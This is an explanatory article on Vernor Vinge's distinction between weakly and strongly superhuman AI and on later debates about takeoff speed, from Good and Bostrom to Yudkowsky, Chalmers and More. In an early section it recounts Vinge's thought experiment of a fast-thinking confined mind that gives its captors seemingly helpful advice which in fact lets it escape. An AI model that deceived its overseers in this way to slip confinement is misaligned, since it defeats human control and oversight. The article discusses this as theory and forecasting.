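# Weakly and strongly superhuman AI as stages of takeoff

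## Origin and meaning of the terms

Weakly superhuman AI has roughly human abilities but runs much faster than a human brain. Strongly superhuman AI thinks better than any human could, however much time the human had. Vernor Vinge, a mathematics professor and science fiction writer, introduced both terms in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA symposium.

Later writers turned the two kinds into two stages. In their account, AI would first reach human level, where it could do roughly the intellectual work a human can, then become weakly superhuman, and then strongly superhuman. They call the whole rise from about human level to far above it the takeoff. Much of the early argument about takeoff was over how long the weakly superhuman stage would last and whether it would happen at all.

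### Good's machine and Vinge's two kinds

The idea of machines surpassing humans is older than either term. The computing pioneer Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", a line that Muehlhauser (2012) includes in a timeline of early arguments about AI in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the idea the form that most later writers adopted. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a still better one, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention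 people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that one would be built in the twentieth century.

This definition has a single threshold. A machine meets it by beating every human at everything, whether it does so by thinking faster or by thinking better. In a passage of the paper quoted at organism.earth, Good remarked that machines have the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation, and humans in imagination, but he did not build that contrast into the definition.

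The two terms come from Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on the "Singularity", his name for the moment when greater-than-human intelligence arrives and older models of the future stop working. Vinge saw four ways to get there: AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and improved human biology. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The essay introduces the two terms almost in passing, while arguing that people could not keep a superhuman machine safely confined.

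Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with only a limited data link to captors who think a million times more slowly. Given years of subjective time, the prisoner would surely find advice that seemed helpful to the captors but also led to escape. At that ratio, a decade of the prisoner's thought takes a little over five minutes of the captors' time. Vinge called this "fast thinking" weak superhumanity, and it doesn't require the prisoner to be cleverer than the captors.

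Vinge added that a weakly superhuman entity would probably burn out after a few weeks of outside time. He gave no reason there, but he was probably thinking of a point he made later in the essay, that a mind of fixed capacity would start to resemble a looping tape after a few thousand years. At that ratio, a few weeks of outside time comes to tens of thousands of years of experience.

By strong superhumanity, Vinge meant more than a human-equivalent mind running faster. He found it hard to say what more it involved, so he offered an analogy. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" The expected answer is no, because the dog would only get more time to think dog thoughts. Perhaps speed alone cannot raise a human mind to whatever lies above it either.

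Vinge's dog analogy shows that, at some point on the scale of minds, a mind can get faster without getting better. Extending this above the human level requires the premise that some possible mind stands to humans roughly as humans stand to dogs, which several of Vinge's critics rejected in 1998. Vinge added in an aside that the result might be different if someone "cleverly rewired" the dog's mind before running it fast. Rewiring would change the mind's architecture as well as its speed, and the aside leaves open whether a fast enough mind could rewire itself. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the slightly changed text printed in the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, keeps the analogy but omits the aside.

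Near the end of the essay, Vinge returns to strong superhumanity and describes some of its features. Strongly superhuman entities would communicate at variable bandwidths, some far higher than speech or writing allows. Pieces of a self could be copied and merged, and self-awareness could grow or shrink to suit the problem. Vinge guesses that such a mind would be a "society of mind", the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's phrase for a mind composed of many lesser agents, and that some of those agents would be very competent on their own.

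These features describe how a mind is built more than how well it thinks. A mind of only human quality could easily have some of them, since anything that runs as software can in principle be copied. The essay therefore contains two tests for strong superhumanity, and they can give different results. A crowd of human-quality programs that copy themselves and pool their memories would have several of the listed features but might still fail the dog test. Writers who adopted Vinge's terms mostly kept the dog test and dropped the list of features.

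### From two kinds to two stages

The idea that the two kinds arrive in sequence came from Vinge's readers, particularly those on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for transhumanists (people who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology). Vinge did not put the two kinds in order in the 1993 essay. He observed that most speculation about superintelligence was based on the weak kind, and advised readers to think about the strong kind instead.

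The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already asked the list in October 1997 whether a human brain, or a dog's, would become a superintelligence merely by being sped up. Bostrom's answer was a qualified yes. A person with enough scrap paper, time and patience can carry out any computation by hand, so a fast enough person could work through the program of a superintelligence, and with some ingenuity so could a dog. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, replied in *Re: Genius dogs* (1997) that the program would then be superintelligent, and the dog would only be its hardware. Yudkowsky wrote that whether speed alone is enough depends on whether one measures intelligence by smartness or by computing power. The objection seems right, since the dog argument concerns a mind that thinks its own thoughts faster, not one that blindly executes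 someone else's program.

In January 1998 the writer Charles Stross (1998) summarised Vinge's distinction for the list in *Re: (Ir)Relevance of Transhumanity in a Strong AI Future*. In Stross's version, a weakly superhuman AI is qualitatively equivalent to a human. It may do a month of thinking in a few minutes, a speed-up of around ten thousand times, but it thinks no better than a human with the same information and the same subjective time. A strongly superhuman AI compares to humans, and to weakly superhuman AIs, as humans compare to a dog or a squirrel. This definition is cleaner than Vinge's own because it holds information and subjective time fixed, so if the machine still comes out well ahead, its advantage is one of quality.

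Stross then argued that if AI is possible at all, the first kind to appear will be weakly superhuman (he credited this to Vinge, though the 1993 essay sets out no such order). With more resources, that AI can do far more thinking than people can in the same period. So if minds of human quality can produce something qualitatively better, the weakly superhuman AI will probably produce it, and sooner than human onlookers expect. The argument depends almost entirely on that last condition, and nobody on the list had evidence that minds of human quality can build a better kind of mind. Dogs that thought much faster presumably could not build one.

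Definitions for a wider public followed in August, when Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, posted a draft entry on superintelligence for the transhumanists' list of frequently asked questions. Bostrom defined a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including wisdom, scientific creativity and social skills. "Weak superintelligence" is a human-like brain running at a higher clock speed, perhaps after uploading (scanning a person's brain and running it as a program). "Strong superintelligence" is faster and also qualitatively superior. Bostrom also used the example of a dog, which no increase in speed would make equivalent to a human. But Bostrom attributed the belief in strong superintelligence to "some people", and warned that the line between weak and strong might not be clear-cut. In a 2014 book, Bostrom instead divided superintelligence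 into forms that are superior by speed, by the number of minds combined, or by quality.

The example in the FAQ entry is an upload that runs a thousand times faster than a biological brain. It would experience 1,000 days of thought, or about 2.7 years, in one calendar day, and a thousand years in one calendar year. Vinge's dog, sped up by the same factor, would live a thousand years of dog life in a year but would still have a dog's mind. The outside world would not speed up, so the upload would wait 19 years of its own time for a laboratory experiment that takes a week.

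Bostrom's definitions of superintelligence and weak superintelligence are slightly in tension. In most fields that depend only on thought, a person of ordinary talent sped up a thousand times would produce more in a day than the best human, but might still never prove a theorem that needed an extraordinary mathematician. Weak superintelligence therefore easily meets the general definition if the measure is output per day, but it is doubtful whether it does if the measure is which problems a mind can solve at all.

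Bostrom (1998) described a separate route to weakly superhuman AI in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*. Most of the paper estimates when computers would match the raw processing power of a human brain, which Bostrom put between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. He extrapolated the growth of computer speed and estimated that computers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. For the software, he looked to neuroscience, and made what he called a wild guess that researchers would know enough about the brain to imitate its basic principles in fifteen years.

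The paper then describes what would happen after human-level AI exists if its software never improved and it learned nothing new, but processors kept getting faster. If processor speed doubles in 18 months, the same AI thinks twice as fast, and after a few more doublings it is a weak superintelligence. Ten doublings multiply speed by 1,024, so the AI would reach the thousandfold speedup described in the FAQ in about fifteen years at that pace, or ten years if each doubling takes twelve months. On this path, AI reaches the weakly superhuman stage gradually, without an intelligence explosion. Bostrom expected faster progress in practice because AIs would help build better AIs, investment would grow sharply, and skills learned by one AI could perhaps be copied into the next without retraining.

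By October 2005 the fastest supercomputer ran at 2.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, which was past the lower estimate for the brain, but Bostrom reported in a postscript that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. This does not undermine the doubling argument, which applies only once human-level software exists, but it means that hardware trends cannot be used to predict when that will happen. In a March 2008 postscript, Bostrom put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

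The 2005 postscript also contains the clearest example of the two kinds as successive stages. An upload on a fast computer would at first be weakly superintelligent, because it would work exactly as the original brain did, only much faster. Someone might then enhance its architecture, which would produce strong superintelligence. Vinge (1998) had said much the same of uploads in *Singularity: Vinge responds*, a message of September 1998. In the most conservative version, Vinge wrote, uploads yield only weak superhumanity. The uploaded people would not become much greater within themselves, although the outside world would still be dealing with a form of superhumanity.

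### Hard and soft takeoff

Vinge sent that message to a debate that the economist Robin Hanson had organised on the Extropians list. Hanson recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that thirteen people commented on the Singularity idea and Vinge answered them. In the message, Vinge distinguished three cases, without giving durations: no Singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. He thought the most likely outcome was a "very hard takeoff" through large numbers of small networked devices. The second most likely was no Singularity, because people never learn to manage the complexity of large software. In his replies to the commentators, he expected a "superfast" transition but hoped for a slow one, which would be much safer.

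Yudkowsky (2001) wrote a glossary entry for hard takeoff in *Re: Transhumanist Definitions*. Vinge (2005) later gave durations for both kinds of takeoff in a talk at a futurist conference. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses three categories instead of two. *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary written for an online reading group, lists them.

| Author and year | Abrupt | In between | Gradual |
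|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1998 | Hard: no duration | None | Soft: no duration |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Hard: hours or weeks | None | Months or decades, with no name attached |
| Vinge, 2005 | Hard: perhaps under 100 hours, without obvious precursors | None | Soft: years |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Fast: minutes to days | Moderate: months or years | Slow: decades or centuries |

Yudkowsky, Vinge and Bostrom classify takeoff speeds differently. A two-week transition would be a hard takeoff for Yudkowsky, but it would exceed Vinge's 100 hours by more than a week and fall into the gap between days and months in Bostrom's scheme. A five-year transition would be soft for Vinge but only moderate for Bostrom. When two people disagree about whether takeoff will be soft, it helps to ask first how many years each expects it to take.

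Bostrom and Vinge also measure takeoff from different starting points. Bostrom counts from human-level machine intelligence to a machine that is radically superintelligent. Vinge in 2005 timed "the transition through the Singularity", and allowed that in a soft takeoff people might dispute where it began and ended. The starting point matters when takeoff includes a weakly superhuman stage. If fast human-like AIs worked alongside people for eight years, and a strongly superhuman one then emerged from their work over a weekend, the takeoff counted from human level would last eight years, which is soft for Vinge and moderate for Bostrom, but counted from the last step it would be about as hard as a takeoff can be.

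### How good a mind is and how fast it improves

"Weak" and "strong" describe a mind at a given moment, while "hard" and "soft" describe a period during which minds change. The two distinctions are easy to confuse, partly because "fast" can describe either a mind that thinks quickly or a takeoff that is over quickly. A fast mind can occur without a fast takeoff, and vice versa. Bostrom's hardware doublings, for example, would produce very fast minds through a slow and predictable process. A strongly superhuman mind could also, in principle, come from decades of patient work on architecture, with no abrupt step.

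Bostrom's 2014 model deals with the second question alone. It treats the pace of improvement as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people and machines put into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists that effort. Doubling the effort makes intelligence grow twice as fast if recalcitrance stays the same, but no faster if recalcitrance also doubles. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point after which most of the effort comes from the system itself. At higher levels of intelligence, the system first equals the whole of human civilisation and then reaches "strong superintelligence". Intelligence is a single quantity in this model, so "strong" refers to a level of intelligence. The equation does not distinguish between a faster mind and a better one, which is the distinction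 the word was meant to express in 1993.

The two questions are related, and Vinge's case for a quick transition depends on the link. He argued that natural selection tests designs in the real world, over generations, while humans can simulate outcomes in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines would run these simulations faster still. In the 1998 debate, Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up as processors do, and disputed that claim in *Singularity: Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998). Vinge's argument concerns speed, the one advantage of a weakly superhuman mind, and he used it to support a rapid transition to strongly superhuman minds, which are of a very different kind.

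For example, if designing a strongly superhuman mind would take one very able person fifty years of thought, a mind of the same ability running at 1,000 times human speed would finish in about 18 days, which is a hard takeoff by Yudkowsky's measure. At ten times human speed it would take five years, a soft takeoff by Vinge's. If half of those fifty years were spent waiting for experiments that a faster mind could not speed up, the job would take at least twenty-five years at any thinking speed. And if the design is beyond human-quality thought, as algebra is beyond a dog, the weakly superhuman stage does not end until someone finds another way to build a better mind.

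## The view that the weakly superhuman stage is short or skipped

Some writers have expected little or no time to pass between human-level AI and strongly superhuman AI. One reason is that very fast machines might soon design better ones, which would make the weakly superhuman stage short. Another is that the first machine with every human ability would also have the abilities of an ordinary computer, so it might already think better than any person, in which case there would be no weakly superhuman stage.

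### Machines that speed up their own designers

The first reason began as an argument about hardware. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, asked what would follow once a machine could solve problems about as well as a human in fields such as mathematics and computer science. People could then buy copies of it and set them to work on better computers. Ray Solomonoff, a physicist by training who worked on machine inference, wrote the process as two equations:

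dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is yearly spending on machine researchers, scaled so that R = 1 would buy machines equivalent to the whole human community in a year at starting prices. The constant A, about 0.173, makes computing power per dollar double every four years if the community stays the same size. As the community grows, computing gets cheaper faster, so the same spending adds more machine researchers.

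Together the equations make the growth of c depend on its own square, so c reaches infinity after a finite time at any level of spending. Solomonoff calculated that this takes 4.6 years for R = 1, 11.1 years for R = 0.1 and 21.5 years for R = 0.01, so a hundredfold cut in spending makes the wait less than five times as long. With R = 0.1, the community takes about five years to double, almost ten to grow tenfold, and only about one more to reach a hundredfold. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, since they depend on computing continuing to get cheaper through technologies that nobody had yet invented. He still thought hundredfold growth within the 11 years was very likely.

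Making a community of human-equivalent researchers a hundred times larger does not make it better in kind. Solomonoff added an afterthought that partly connects greater size to greater ability. Human scientists can share their ideas only by talking, which is slow and loses a great deal, whereas the parts of one large machine could share everything. He therefore expected a machine with n times the processing capacity to do much more than n times as much science.

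Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, announced a web page called *Staring into the Singularity* that reduced a similar idea to a few lines. The philosopher David Chalmers later quoted them: Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls the idea a "speed explosion". Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, as the designers experience those years. Once human-level AIs are the designers, the first doubling takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and so on:

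2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

The tenth doubling makes the machines 1,024 times as fast as at the start and comes about a day and a half before the four years are up. Human designers working at the original pace would have needed twenty years for ten doublings.

The sum is correct only if every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each took one and a half times as much work as the last, the series would still converge, but to eight years. If each took twice as much, the extra speed would only cancel the extra work, and speed would go on doubling every two years. Hanson objected on the Extropians list in 1998 that doubling times had not shortened in proportion as more people worked on computer hardware, which suggests that the work does get harder. (Modern growth models of AI research put measured numbers on the same question.)

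The machines also have to speed up every part of the job. Suppose that one month of the original two-year doubling time goes to work that faster thought cannot shorten, such as fitting out a factory. Ten doublings would then take about four years and eight months, after which speed would double about once a month. Growth would still be extraordinarily fast, but speed would never become infinite. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics would also impose a ceiling, though he sees little reason to think that human brains are near it.

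Finally, the machines have to do the designing themselves, rather than just serve as tools for human designers. In a later essay, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagined giving Intel's engineers sealed computers from 2018. He thought it would be a mistake to expect chip progress to speed up as much as the computers had, because the engineers would still be thinking at human speed.

Even if all of this holds, the series produces a very fast machine of human quality, which is weakly superhuman. Yudkowsky knew this, and in a December 1996 message he quoted the web page's separate definition of "smartness", which depends on what a mind finds obvious, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. He told the list in 1998 that the series was only an illustration of positive feedback and left out gains in intelligence altogether. He later marked the page obsolete. According to Chalmers,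 by 2010 Yudkowsky no longer endorsed its 2021 date for the Singularity or its argument from hardware trends.

### Yudkowsky's loop of intelligence, efficiency and power

Yudkowsky's next argument, about better minds, was a reply to the philosopher Max More. In the 1998 debate, More had accepted that human-level AI would come but doubted that it would lead at once to something drastically more intelligent. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) called this the best objection anyone had raised. He posted the main passages of his reply to the Extropians list on 7 September as *Human AI to superhuman*.

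The reply concerns a "seed AI", a program that can improve its own code and may start out far less capable than a person. Yudkowsky describes its progress in terms of power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is the computing hardware it can use, and efficiency is how much intelligence it gets from a given amount of power. Intelligence results from the other two, but it also affects efficiency, because a more intelligent program is better at optimising its own code. Over a few months power is roughly fixed, even if the AI has the whole internet to run on, so at first the feedback is between intelligence and efficiency, with gains in each increasing the other.

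What happens next depends on how large each gain is compared with the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the programmers raise the AI's intelligence by 10 points. If each gain leads to another half its size, the AI gains 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, and levels off 20 points above where it started. Yudkowsky calls the AI "bottlenecked" when the gains die out, which happens where extra intelligence hardly improves efficiency. If each gain leads to another at least as large, the rise sustains itself, and he calls the place where this begins the Transcend Point. The Singularity Point is further on, where the AI is intelligent enough to increase its power as well, for example by designing better circuits.

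Yudkowsky expected the main bottleneck to come when the AI could tune its existing routines but did not understand its own architecture. His precedent was EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that discovered useful rules of thumb in several fields but could not program itself to enter new ones. A seed AI stuck at this point could search longer and more widely, in effect running ten times slower to become ten times more powerful, but that might not be enough if the flaw was deep in its design. Once it understood its architecture, it could write itself new abilities, and Yudkowsky thought it would then "go all the way".

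He expected a large jump at that moment because the less efficient the original program was, the more the AI would gain by rewriting it. Human programmers might be so clumsy that a crude seed AI would need a hundred times the computing power of a brain. If it then made itself as efficient as a brain, its old intelligence would take up only 1% of its hardware, and it could use the other 99% to become more intelligent still.

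Yudkowsky forecast a stall followed by a "sharp snap upwards". The snap would begin below human level, pass it quickly, and end only when the AI was intelligent enough to build new infrastructure very fast, probably with nanotechnology. On this path the AI would not stop at human level or at the level of a fast human.

Yudkowsky's reason for thinking that the snap would not stop at human level is the best argument that the weakly superhuman stage would be skipped. An AI with all human abilities would also have what he called the AI Advantage, the rapid and exact calculation that computers already do. He imagined merging the chess champion Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, the computer that had beaten him in 1997. The merged player could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and have a million moves checked within a fraction of a second. With closer integration, the player might look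 at a dozen positions, as Kasparov does, but they would be the dozen most plausible positions five moves ahead. An AI might also have a "codic cortex", a sense for computer code like the human sense for shapes. People lack one, so they write code about as well as they would do geometry without a visual cortex. An AI that had one would be better than humans at programming, the skill it most needs to improve itself, even if it ran no faster than a human brain. Yudkowsky concluded that "human-equivalent" AI would already be well past human.

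Whether a human-equivalent AI would quickly become superhuman depends partly on what "human-equivalent" means, and Yudkowsky used the phrase in two ways. In the first, the AI has every human ability plus the AI Advantage, so it is superhuman by definition. In the second, it has only some human abilities, and the AI Advantage makes up for the rest, so it performs about as well as a person overall. Because that overall level already includes the advantage, the advantage can't also carry the AI past human level. He applied the second sense to a seed AI programmed so efficiently that it reached human-equivalent ability on a tenth of a brain's computing power. It might stay at human level for years because it would have no wasted hardware to reclaim.

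Yudkowsky's second concession went further. He admitted that the roughly equal intelligence of all humans could be a coincidence or could mark a bottleneck that every kind of mind runs into. He had himself proposed "Algernon's Law", the idea that any simple enhancement of the human mind must have an evolutionary disadvantage, or evolution would already have made it. He answered that human intelligence does not wire human brains. Genes and development do, and they do not improve when people become more intelligent. The human plateau is therefore weak evidence about a program that can rewrite itself. This is a good answer, but it only removes a reason to expect a stall, without giving a reason to expect gains large enough to sustain themselves.

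Yudkowsky thought that a stall at human level would last two or three doublings of computing power, and ten years at most. He did not derive the ten-year limit. Three doublings at eighteen months each take four and a half years, so ten years is generous if the AI lacks only hardware, but a stall caused by a missing idea has no obvious limit. Ten years at human level would also be a soft takeoff by Vinge's later definition.

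The analysis's main weakness is that it does not estimate how much each gain in intelligence adds to the next. Yudkowsky wrote that different amounts of power could put a bottleneck "almost anywhere", and he called his own placement of the last bottleneck a guess. The loop explains why a snap is possible and what would cause one, but it is also consistent with a stall below, at, or somewhat above human level.

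### Horizon and Transcend

Yudkowsky's contribution to the debate that Hanson organised in 1998 divides the same process into two phases. The first, Horizon, begins with the first "transhuman", or with a specialist who is beyond human in at least one area. Technology and minds then improve each other, but each round has to go through the outside world, so this phase can last a generation. The second phase, Transcend, begins when the transhumans write a seed AI, which usually takes them under a year. The AI improves its own software without waiting for anyone to build anything. Yudkowsky wrote that all of Transcend could take a fraction of a second, starting from a seed far below human level.

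Like the weakly superhuman stage, Horizon comes between human minds and vastly greater ones. But the minds in Horizon are smarter than people, at least in some ways, while a weakly superhuman mind is only faster. The minds in Horizon may also be enhanced humans rather than AIs. Yudkowsky feared that a long Horizon would bring wars fought with nanotechnology, so he preferred that someone write a seed AI before there were any transhumans, in which case the dangerous part of Horizon need not happen. He allowed for a stage above human level that lasts decades, but only if people improve themselves before anyone builds a self-improving AI.

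The fraction of a second is hard to believe even on Yudkowsky's own assumptions. On hardware with a hundred times the power of a brain, half a second provides as much computation as a brain performs in 50 seconds. With that much computation, the seed AI would have to redesign itself from below human level to far above it and check that the new designs worked. Elsewhere in the debate he was more cautious and put the Singularity between an hour and a year after the creation of an AI with superhuman scientific ability. He also wrote about what "usually" happens to intelligent species, although humans are the only species known to have reached this point.

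### Chalmers's argument from AI to AI++

Chalmers gave the case its most careful form in 2010. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a later critique, the first component of any such claim is the quantity that will grow. Chalmers chose intelligence, and he stipulated that an increase in speed alone does not count as an increase in intelligence. He then defined three levels:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
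- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

A copy of an average person's mind running a million times faster is weakly superhuman in Vinge's sense, but for Chalmers it is only AI. His levels therefore contain no weakly superhuman stage. AI++ is roughly strong superhumanity, with a mouse in place of Vinge's dog. The argument has three premises:

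1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

Chalmers's premises imply that there will be AI++ within centuries. Each premise holds only in the absence of "defeaters", such as a disaster, a ban, or a lack of interest in building the next system. Chalmers chose loose time limits to make the premises easier to accept, and he thought that "within years" would be reasonable for the second and third. As stated, however, the argument allows for a rise from AI to AI++ that could take several decades. That is slow by most definitions of takeoff, and it leaves plenty of time for fast machines of human quality to exist before AI++.

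Chalmers's main argument for the first premise is that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it, and that an emulation would be AI. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if its users can easily improve it and get more intelligent systems. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible. Machine learning probably is, since researchers can improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer. Brain emulation isn't extendible, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. If the first AI is an emulation, a different method has to produce AI+. Chalmers expected emulations to help find that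 method, perhaps by running on faster hardware or in large groups. Such emulations would be weakly superhuman, so on this route his argument requires a weakly superhuman stage. Its length would depend on how hard the better method is to find.

The third premise is Good's intelligence explosion set out as a proof by induction. Let AI<sub>1</sub> be the first AI+, AI<sub>0</sub> its maker, who may be human, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. If every system in the series can make a successor at least δ more intelligent than itself, enough steps will lead to AI++. Chalmers supports this condition with his proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

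Getting from AI+ to AI++ depends heavily on this thesis. Suppose that AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, on some suitable scale, and that each system is 10% more intelligent than the one before. Reaching AI++ then takes 49 generations, which fits into thirty years if each takes about seven months. Now suppose instead that the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, an example Chalmers gives. Intelligence then never rises more than about 21% above its starting point, however many generations follow. Every system would be AI+, but none would come close to AI++.

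Chalmers also says that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other, but that they are most powerful together. He imagines a greater-than-human machine that can produce, in two years of its own time, a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. If this continued, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within four years. After ten generations the machines would be 1,024 times as fast but only about 2.6 times as intelligent, so great speed would come many generations before great intelligence, though not long before it in time. If physical limits stopped the speed-up there, the remaining 39 generations would take about 17 hours each, or four weeks in all. This is the strongest quantitative case for a short stage. It does not need infinite speed, but it does need every 10% gain to keep taking only two years of the machine's own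 time, with no delays that a faster mind cannot shorten.

The evidence for the proportionality thesis is thin. Chalmers points out that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. But this is a single case, and Turing built on the mathematics of his time. Computer chess is a better test because it has an agreed measure of skill. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy reports that the ratings of chess programs rose in almost a straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and algorithm performance both grew exponentially. If intelligence behaves like a chess rating, each further gain requires a larger proportional increase in effort than the thesis suggests.

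But chess ratings also show why the question is hard to settle. A player rated 100 points higher should win about 64% of the time, and every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so when ratings rise steadily, the odds rise exponentially. The same history can look like steady or explosive progress depending on the scale, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence in general. Chalmers acknowledged that the argument will succeed on some measures and fail on others. He asked only for a measure close enough to the ordinary idea of intelligence that "far greater than human" still means something.

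Two years after the article, the journal that published it had gathered 26 responses. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers wrote that his argument might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on it. The AI researcher Drew McDermott came closest, objecting that ever-smaller increases converge to a limit. Chalmers answered that he had defined each step as an increase of at least δ. He did, but a critic can accept that definition and still deny that every system will be able to build a successor that improves on it by δ.

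Chalmers's reply also includes a parody that a teacher in Berkeley put to him. A "superteacher" is better than any existing teacher at all kinds of teaching, including teaching teachers. A superteacher could therefore train a still better one, and there would be a teaching explosion. This reasoning has the same form as Good's, but nobody expects a teaching explosion. Chalmers suggested that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the limits of the human brain would eventually make the gains level off. An AI could in principle change its successors' hardware and design, which a teacher cannot do, and the case for an intelligence explosion rests on that difference.

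If the proportionality thesis fails, Chalmers argues from speed and numbers instead. He imagines a being that does in one second what the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses in five years, a speed-up of about 160 million. He writes that if such a being is not as far above people as people are above mice, it is at least as far above people as people are above dogs. Vinge had used the example of a dog to argue the opposite, that no amount of speed would let a mind close a gap of that kind.

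## The view that speed comes easily and a better mind does not

Some of Vinge's readers agreed that human-level AI would soon run much faster than people but doubted that it would soon think better. If they are right, the weakly superhuman stage is easy to reach and could last a long time. Max More and Robin Hanson argued for versions of this view in the 1998 debate, and the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall gave numerical estimates for a similar one in 2007.

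### More's doubts about the second step

Hanson organised the debate because he thought people discussing the Singularity ranged too widely to examine any one claim. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson were among those who did not. Vinge replied to those who commented, and an open discussion then ran from 6 to 20 September.

Max More questioned the assumptions that superintelligence follows quickly and almost automatically once AI reaches human level, and that everything then changes within a few weeks at most. Vinge repeated both assumptions in his reply.

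More accepted part of the first assumption, that once AI had human-level abilities, weak superhumanity would probably follow just from faster processing. But a very fast human-level mind would still have a human's limited imagination and trouble with long chains of reasoning. It would also have to run experiments, wait for the results, and get the cooperation of slower minds. In More's view, a few such minds would make little difference to the world. Millions of them working together would bring impressively quick progress, but still no sudden break.

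He doubted that human-level AIs would take the next step, because cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not used it to reach a higher level. He argued that speed alone would not let AIs do better, since many researchers can match one fast thinker by dividing the work. In his view, researchers lack fundamentally better ideas about intelligence.

The human record is weaker evidence than More suggests. Suppose that 10,000 researchers had worked on the problem for 40 years, which is 400,000 years of work in all. A million AIs, each thinking at a thousand times human speed, would do as much thinking in three and a half hours. The researchers' failure is little evidence that the AIs would fail after far more work, unless the problem is beyond human-quality minds altogether, and More did not claim that. Dividing the work among more people is also a poor substitute for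 speed when each step depends on the one before, so a thousand mathematicians can't necessarily finish in one day a proof that would take one of them a thousand days.

In More's view, enormous improvements in intelligence would take years, decades or even centuries, though he thought the next improvement after the first superintelligence should come more easily. Even the short end of his range is a soft takeoff by Vinge's later definition, but the range is so wide that it hardly counts as a forecast.

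His objection to the second assumption was that a far better mind would still need money and would have to work with people and companies that move slowly. Businesses had used computers for decades before the gains in productivity became visible. This is why More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". The objection applies equally to weakly and strongly superhuman minds, so it doesn't help much in estimating how long the weak stage would last. It is more relevant to how long people would take to notice that the stage had ended.

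### How much the slow parts matter

More gave no numbers for the time that fast minds would spend waiting. Computer designers have a formula for this kind of problem, known as Amdahl's law after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. It gives the overall gain when only part of a job gets faster:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If thinking takes up 90% of a research project's time and becomes 1,000 times faster, the whole project goes about 9.9 times faster. Nearly all the remaining time goes to experiments. Even if thinking became a million times faster, as it is for Vinge's prisoner, the project would go just under 10 times faster.

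| Share of the work that is thought | Total speed-up if thought is 10 times faster | Total speed-up if thought is 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

If human researchers would need a century to design a strongly superhuman mind, an AI that thinks a thousand times faster would need about ten years when 90% of the work is thinking, and about 13 months when 99% is. At these speeds, the share of the work that isn't thinking matters much more than how fast the AI thinks.

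That share is fixed in the formula, which is the formula's main weakness here. A fast mind could think for much longer before each experiment and so need fewer experiments, or it could run many at once. It could also replace some with simulations, which was Vinge's reason for expecting a quick transition. AI research is a favourable case because most of its experiments are computer programs, but both those programs and the AI that designs them need computing power.

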